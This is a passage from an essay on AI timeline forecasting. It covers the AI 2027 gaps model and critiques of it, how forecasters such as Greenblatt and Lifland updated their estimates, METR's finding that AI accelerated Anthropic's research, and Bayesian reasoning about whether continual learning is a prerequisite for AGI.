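The totals understate the expected wait because the estimates have long upper tails. Lifland's range for working without tests ran from 0.8 to 45 months. On the lognormal curve he used, that gives a median of 6 months but an average of about 21, because a small chance of a very long delay raises the average. The gaps were also correlated in the model, which makes it more likely that several of them take a long time together.

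The last gap in the list is an allowance for unknown problems, which makes up 13% of Lifland's total and 20% of FutureSearch's. One contributor to *Comments on AI 2027*, an online discussion, objected that this way of forecasting has a poor record because people discover more gaps once they have crossed the ones they named. In reply, another participant accepted the warning, with chess as an example, but argued that earlier tests had been much further from the real goal than this one. The work inside OpenAI and Google partly supports the objection. The named gap for working without tests seems to describe the trouble quite well, but Lifland's estimate of 6 months now looks short beside FutureSearch's 18.

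The table gives each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. These take less calendar time in the model, which assumes that AI will speed up AI research. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. In the model, algorithms accounted for about half of all progress and computing power for the rest. If algorithms are improving 1.87 times as fast as in 2024, total progress runs at 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.87, or 1.43 times the 2024 pace, and a month's worth of progress takes about three weeks. The speed-up grows as the gaps close, so later gaps take much less time than the table lists.

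The model's median was December 2028 with Lifland's numbers, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's own account, gives November 2033 after allowing for influences outside the model. All three agreed on the method and on what was missing, but their dates differed by about five years because nobody had good data on how long most of the gaps would take to cross.

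### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of the forecast. Among other things, it criticized the assumption that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do would take 10% less time than the one before, which Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% chance. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many such doublings would take only 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months, so the task length would become infinite in less than four years.

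| Task length an AI must reach, starting from 15 minutes | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| Ten working years | 73 months | 37 months |

Raising the requirement from a month to ten years adds two and a half years to the wait if the doubling time is steady, but only nine months if doubling times shrink. If they shrink, the starting point hardly matters either. A system that could manage only 15-second tasks, but was improving at the same rate, would also reach an infinite task length in 45 months. Assuming that doubling times shrink therefore determines most of the forecast, whatever AI can do now. Lifland replied that this assumption mattered much more in a simpler model based on task length alone than in the gaps model, and that anyone who lowered the starting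 point should also lower the chance that doublings speed up.

titotal also found that the date forecast for RE-Bench was inconsistent with the trend in task length, and objected that the curve fitted to RE-Bench rested on a guess about the highest possible score. Lifland's team defended the guess as better than fitting nothing. It accepted that the model might do better without RE-Bench, dropped one of its arguments for accelerating doublings, and apologised for a graph it had promoted that did not closely match the model's typical results.

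In May 2025 Lifland had already moved the gaps model's median to March 2030, mainly because the first version had allowed too little for diminishing returns on research effort. In December 2025 the team disclosed a programming error. At one point in the model, the code had algorithms improving 3.06 times as fast as in 2024, when the correct figure was 1.87. That error alone had made the median about nine months too early.

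### Greenblatt's update of August 2025

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought that 2025 might bring a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Companies were greatly increasing the amount of trial-and-error training and finishing much larger training runs. He reasoned that if these worked as well as they might, AI could by August complete eight-hour software tasks half the time. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and METR estimated that it could complete tasks of about two and a quarter hours half the time. Progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, but without a jump. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

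His odds went from 1:3 to 3:17, so he treated the absence of a jump as about half as likely if full automation was near as if it was not. Estimates of 45% and 85% for those two probabilities would give that result. They also imply that the jump had a 25% chance of happening, judged beforehand, and that his forecast should have risen to 55% if it had. A 25% chance of a 55% forecast and a 75% chance of a 15% forecast average out at the original 25%. Anyone who lowers a forecast because something failed to happen can use the same calculation to check how far the forecast would have risen if it had happened. If the forecast would hardly have risen, the reduction was too large.

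The update was reasonable because he had said what a jump would look like and when it should appear. Eight months without one were therefore useful evidence, although a forecaster would normally learn very little from eight months of slow progress on an open problem.

Other people became more doubtful that autumn. Twyman describes in *Daily AI Report from D.C* how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and said AGI was a decade away. By December, after trying new agents, he was writing that his profession was "being dramatically refactored". The podcaster Rob Wiblin decided early in 2026 that AI was in a slump, and admitted within months that he had been wrong.

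According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate that autumn was well above this. After investigating Anthropic from the inside, METR concluded that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because of AI.

That does not make the 2025 update a mistake, since Greenblatt left a 15% chance of full automation before 2029, which may still happen. The important question is whether forecasters raise their estimates as readily as they lower them. If a doubled pace is four times as likely when full automation is near as when it is not, it raises Greenblatt's 15% to 41%.

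### How far the AI 2027 forecasters moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts shifted in the same way after *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it projected less help from AI before that point. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the team, wrote at the time, "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" (quoted in Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). Within four months, the team was moving its forecast earlier again.

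| Date | Milestone | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (gaps model) | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder (gaps model) | March 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The final change is larger than it looks because the milestones differ and the last is the most demanding. A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think this is likely to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their main reason is the METR report, from which they infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up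 that large by November at under 4%.

An outcome that had only a 4% chance under a model should lower confidence in the model as well as change its inputs. Suppose someone had been 80% sure that the model was sound and put the other 20% on a rival view, in which AI research speeds up more abruptly and the same outcome had a 30% chance. Their confidence in the model should fall to about 35%. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's figure. They also used several simpler methods, most of which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

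Not everyone followed them. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of reactions to the METR report, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that some people are overreacting. In a pilot study described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters with AI expertise had given a median 20% chance that AI would soon fit six years of progress into two, and superforecasters had given 8%. That would require triple the pace for two years, so a doubled pace falls short.

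### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as an employee does, has been at the centre of the argument since 2025. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how a neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its units. Training it on something new changes those numbers and tends to erase what they held before. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Companies therefore fix a model's weights before they release it, so a mistake it makes one day doesn't change the network used the next.

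Developers can work around a model's fixed weights by adding a small set of trainable ones on top, which suits minor adjustments but not a whole new skill. They can also give the model up to about two million words or word fragments to work with at once, or a database to look things up in.

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. He compared the existing way of teaching models to giving each saxophone student one try, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, which he said would never produce a saxophonist. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him that autumn and guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

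Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Hassabis agrees with Patel that AGI needs continual learning, but his short forecast for AGI implies he expects a solution soon. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more pessimistic than any of them. He has argued for years that larger neural networks will not produce reliable reasoning or a sound model of the world, and that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

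Others doubt that continual learning matters so much. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects ordinary scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models could transform the world without continual learning. Patel and Lambert could therefore agree about how hard continual learning is and still give very different dates for AGI.

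Google has published two partial results. Its Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that changes its weights in response to surprising input, while the main network stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, borrows from how the brain learns at several speeds. Such results are modest evidence that a solution is near, but they came from small-scale research, and nobody has shown that either method works in a model the size of a commercial one.

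AI systems have since solved Millennium Prize Problems and, by METR's estimate, roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of research. Learning on the job might have seemed essential for both. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public version of the report, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered continual learning.

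Marcus's forecast for mathematics was especially poor. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw what AI would do in the field, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus could reply that some of the new proofs depend on proof checkers, which are programs that follow explicit rules, much as he recommends. That is a fair point about method, but he was still wrong about the timing.

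### How an optimist and a sceptic should each update

Suppose an optimist and a sceptic both think continual learning is either easy, with a 50% chance of a solution each year, or hard, with a 5% chance. The optimist is 80% sure it is easy, and the sceptic 10%. The optimist sees a 50% chance that the technology needs continual learning at all, and the sceptic 90%. Both see a 50% chance that everything else will be ready within five years. The formula for a prerequisite of uncertain necessity then gives a 46% chance of arrival within five years for the optimist and 19% for the sceptic.

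Over the next year, nobody solves continual learning, while AI proves famous theorems and speeds up its own development. The lack of a solution lowers the optimist's confidence that the problem is easy from 80% to 68%, and the sceptic's from 10% to under 6%.

The achievements are evidence about whether the technology needs continual learning, but the strength of that evidence depends on which technology is being forecast. For transformative AI that works mainly by speeding up science, suppose a year with these achievements had a 10% chance of happening if continual learning was necessary and a 50% chance if it was not. For AGI, the figures might be 40% and 50%, because proving a theorem is weak evidence of whether a system could adapt to an unfamiliar job.

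| | Both goals, before the year | Transformative AI, after it | AGI, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 46% | 48% | 44% |
| Sceptic | 19% | 26% | 18% |

The sceptic should raise the forecast for transformative AI by nearly half, even though the capability is still missing. The optimist already expected transformative AI to be possible without it, so that forecast should change less. Neither should change the forecast for AGI much. In practice, the same achievements also make it more likely that everything else will be ready. If the probability of that rises from 50% to 70%, the forecasts for transformative AI become 67% for the optimist and 37% for the sceptic.

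If Douglas's date passes without a solution, an optimist who expected one in 2026 also has to accept that the forecast failed. Replying only that a solution was never needed would be using the achievements to excuse the failed forecast. The achievements and the missed date are evidence on different questions, and a forecaster should count both.

### Five years or fifty

A sceptic can still ask why a missing breakthrough should take five years and not fifty, and many optimists give no reason for the smaller number. Someone who has no idea of the scale might spread their belief evenly over the order of magnitude, so that a wait of one to ten years is as probable as a wait of ten to a hundred. That gives a 35% chance of a solution within five years and a 15% chance that it takes more than fifty. After five years without success, the chance that the total wait exceeds fifty years rises to 23%.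 Not knowing the scale is therefore no reason to expect a solution within five years, but it is even less reason to expect a wait of more than fifty. One of the optimists Cremer interviewed made the related point that giving human-level AI a 0.1% chance within ten years requires being more than 99% sure that many reasonable pictures of the world are wrong.

The sceptic has a better argument, which is that researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for some 36 years without solving it. Sevilla and Erdil's rule, under which the median remaining wait equals the wait so far, gives only a 12% chance of a solution in the next five years and a 58% chance in the next fifty. But for most of that time few people worked on the problem, and nobody had today's models to work with. If half of all the effort so far came in the last three years, the total equals six years of work at the present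 pace, and the rule then gives a 45% chance (5/11) of a solution within five more years. If AI doubles the pace of this research too, the chance is 63%.

These figures depend heavily on the guess about effort, which nobody has measured, and they cover only one breakthrough. If AGI needs two unrelated breakthroughs, each with a 45% chance of arriving within five years, the chance of getting both in that time is 20%. With three, it is 9%. A sceptic would therefore make a stronger case for a long wait by showing that other, unrelated pieces are also missing than by arguing that continual learning looks hard. In 2020, many lists of missing capabilities included fluent grammar, long plans and original proofs, and each has since arrived or come much closer.

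A forecast that continual learning alone will take fifty years would need evidence of difficulty like that for P versus NP, where mathematicians have proved that whole families of methods cannot work. There is no comparable theorem about neural networks that keep learning.
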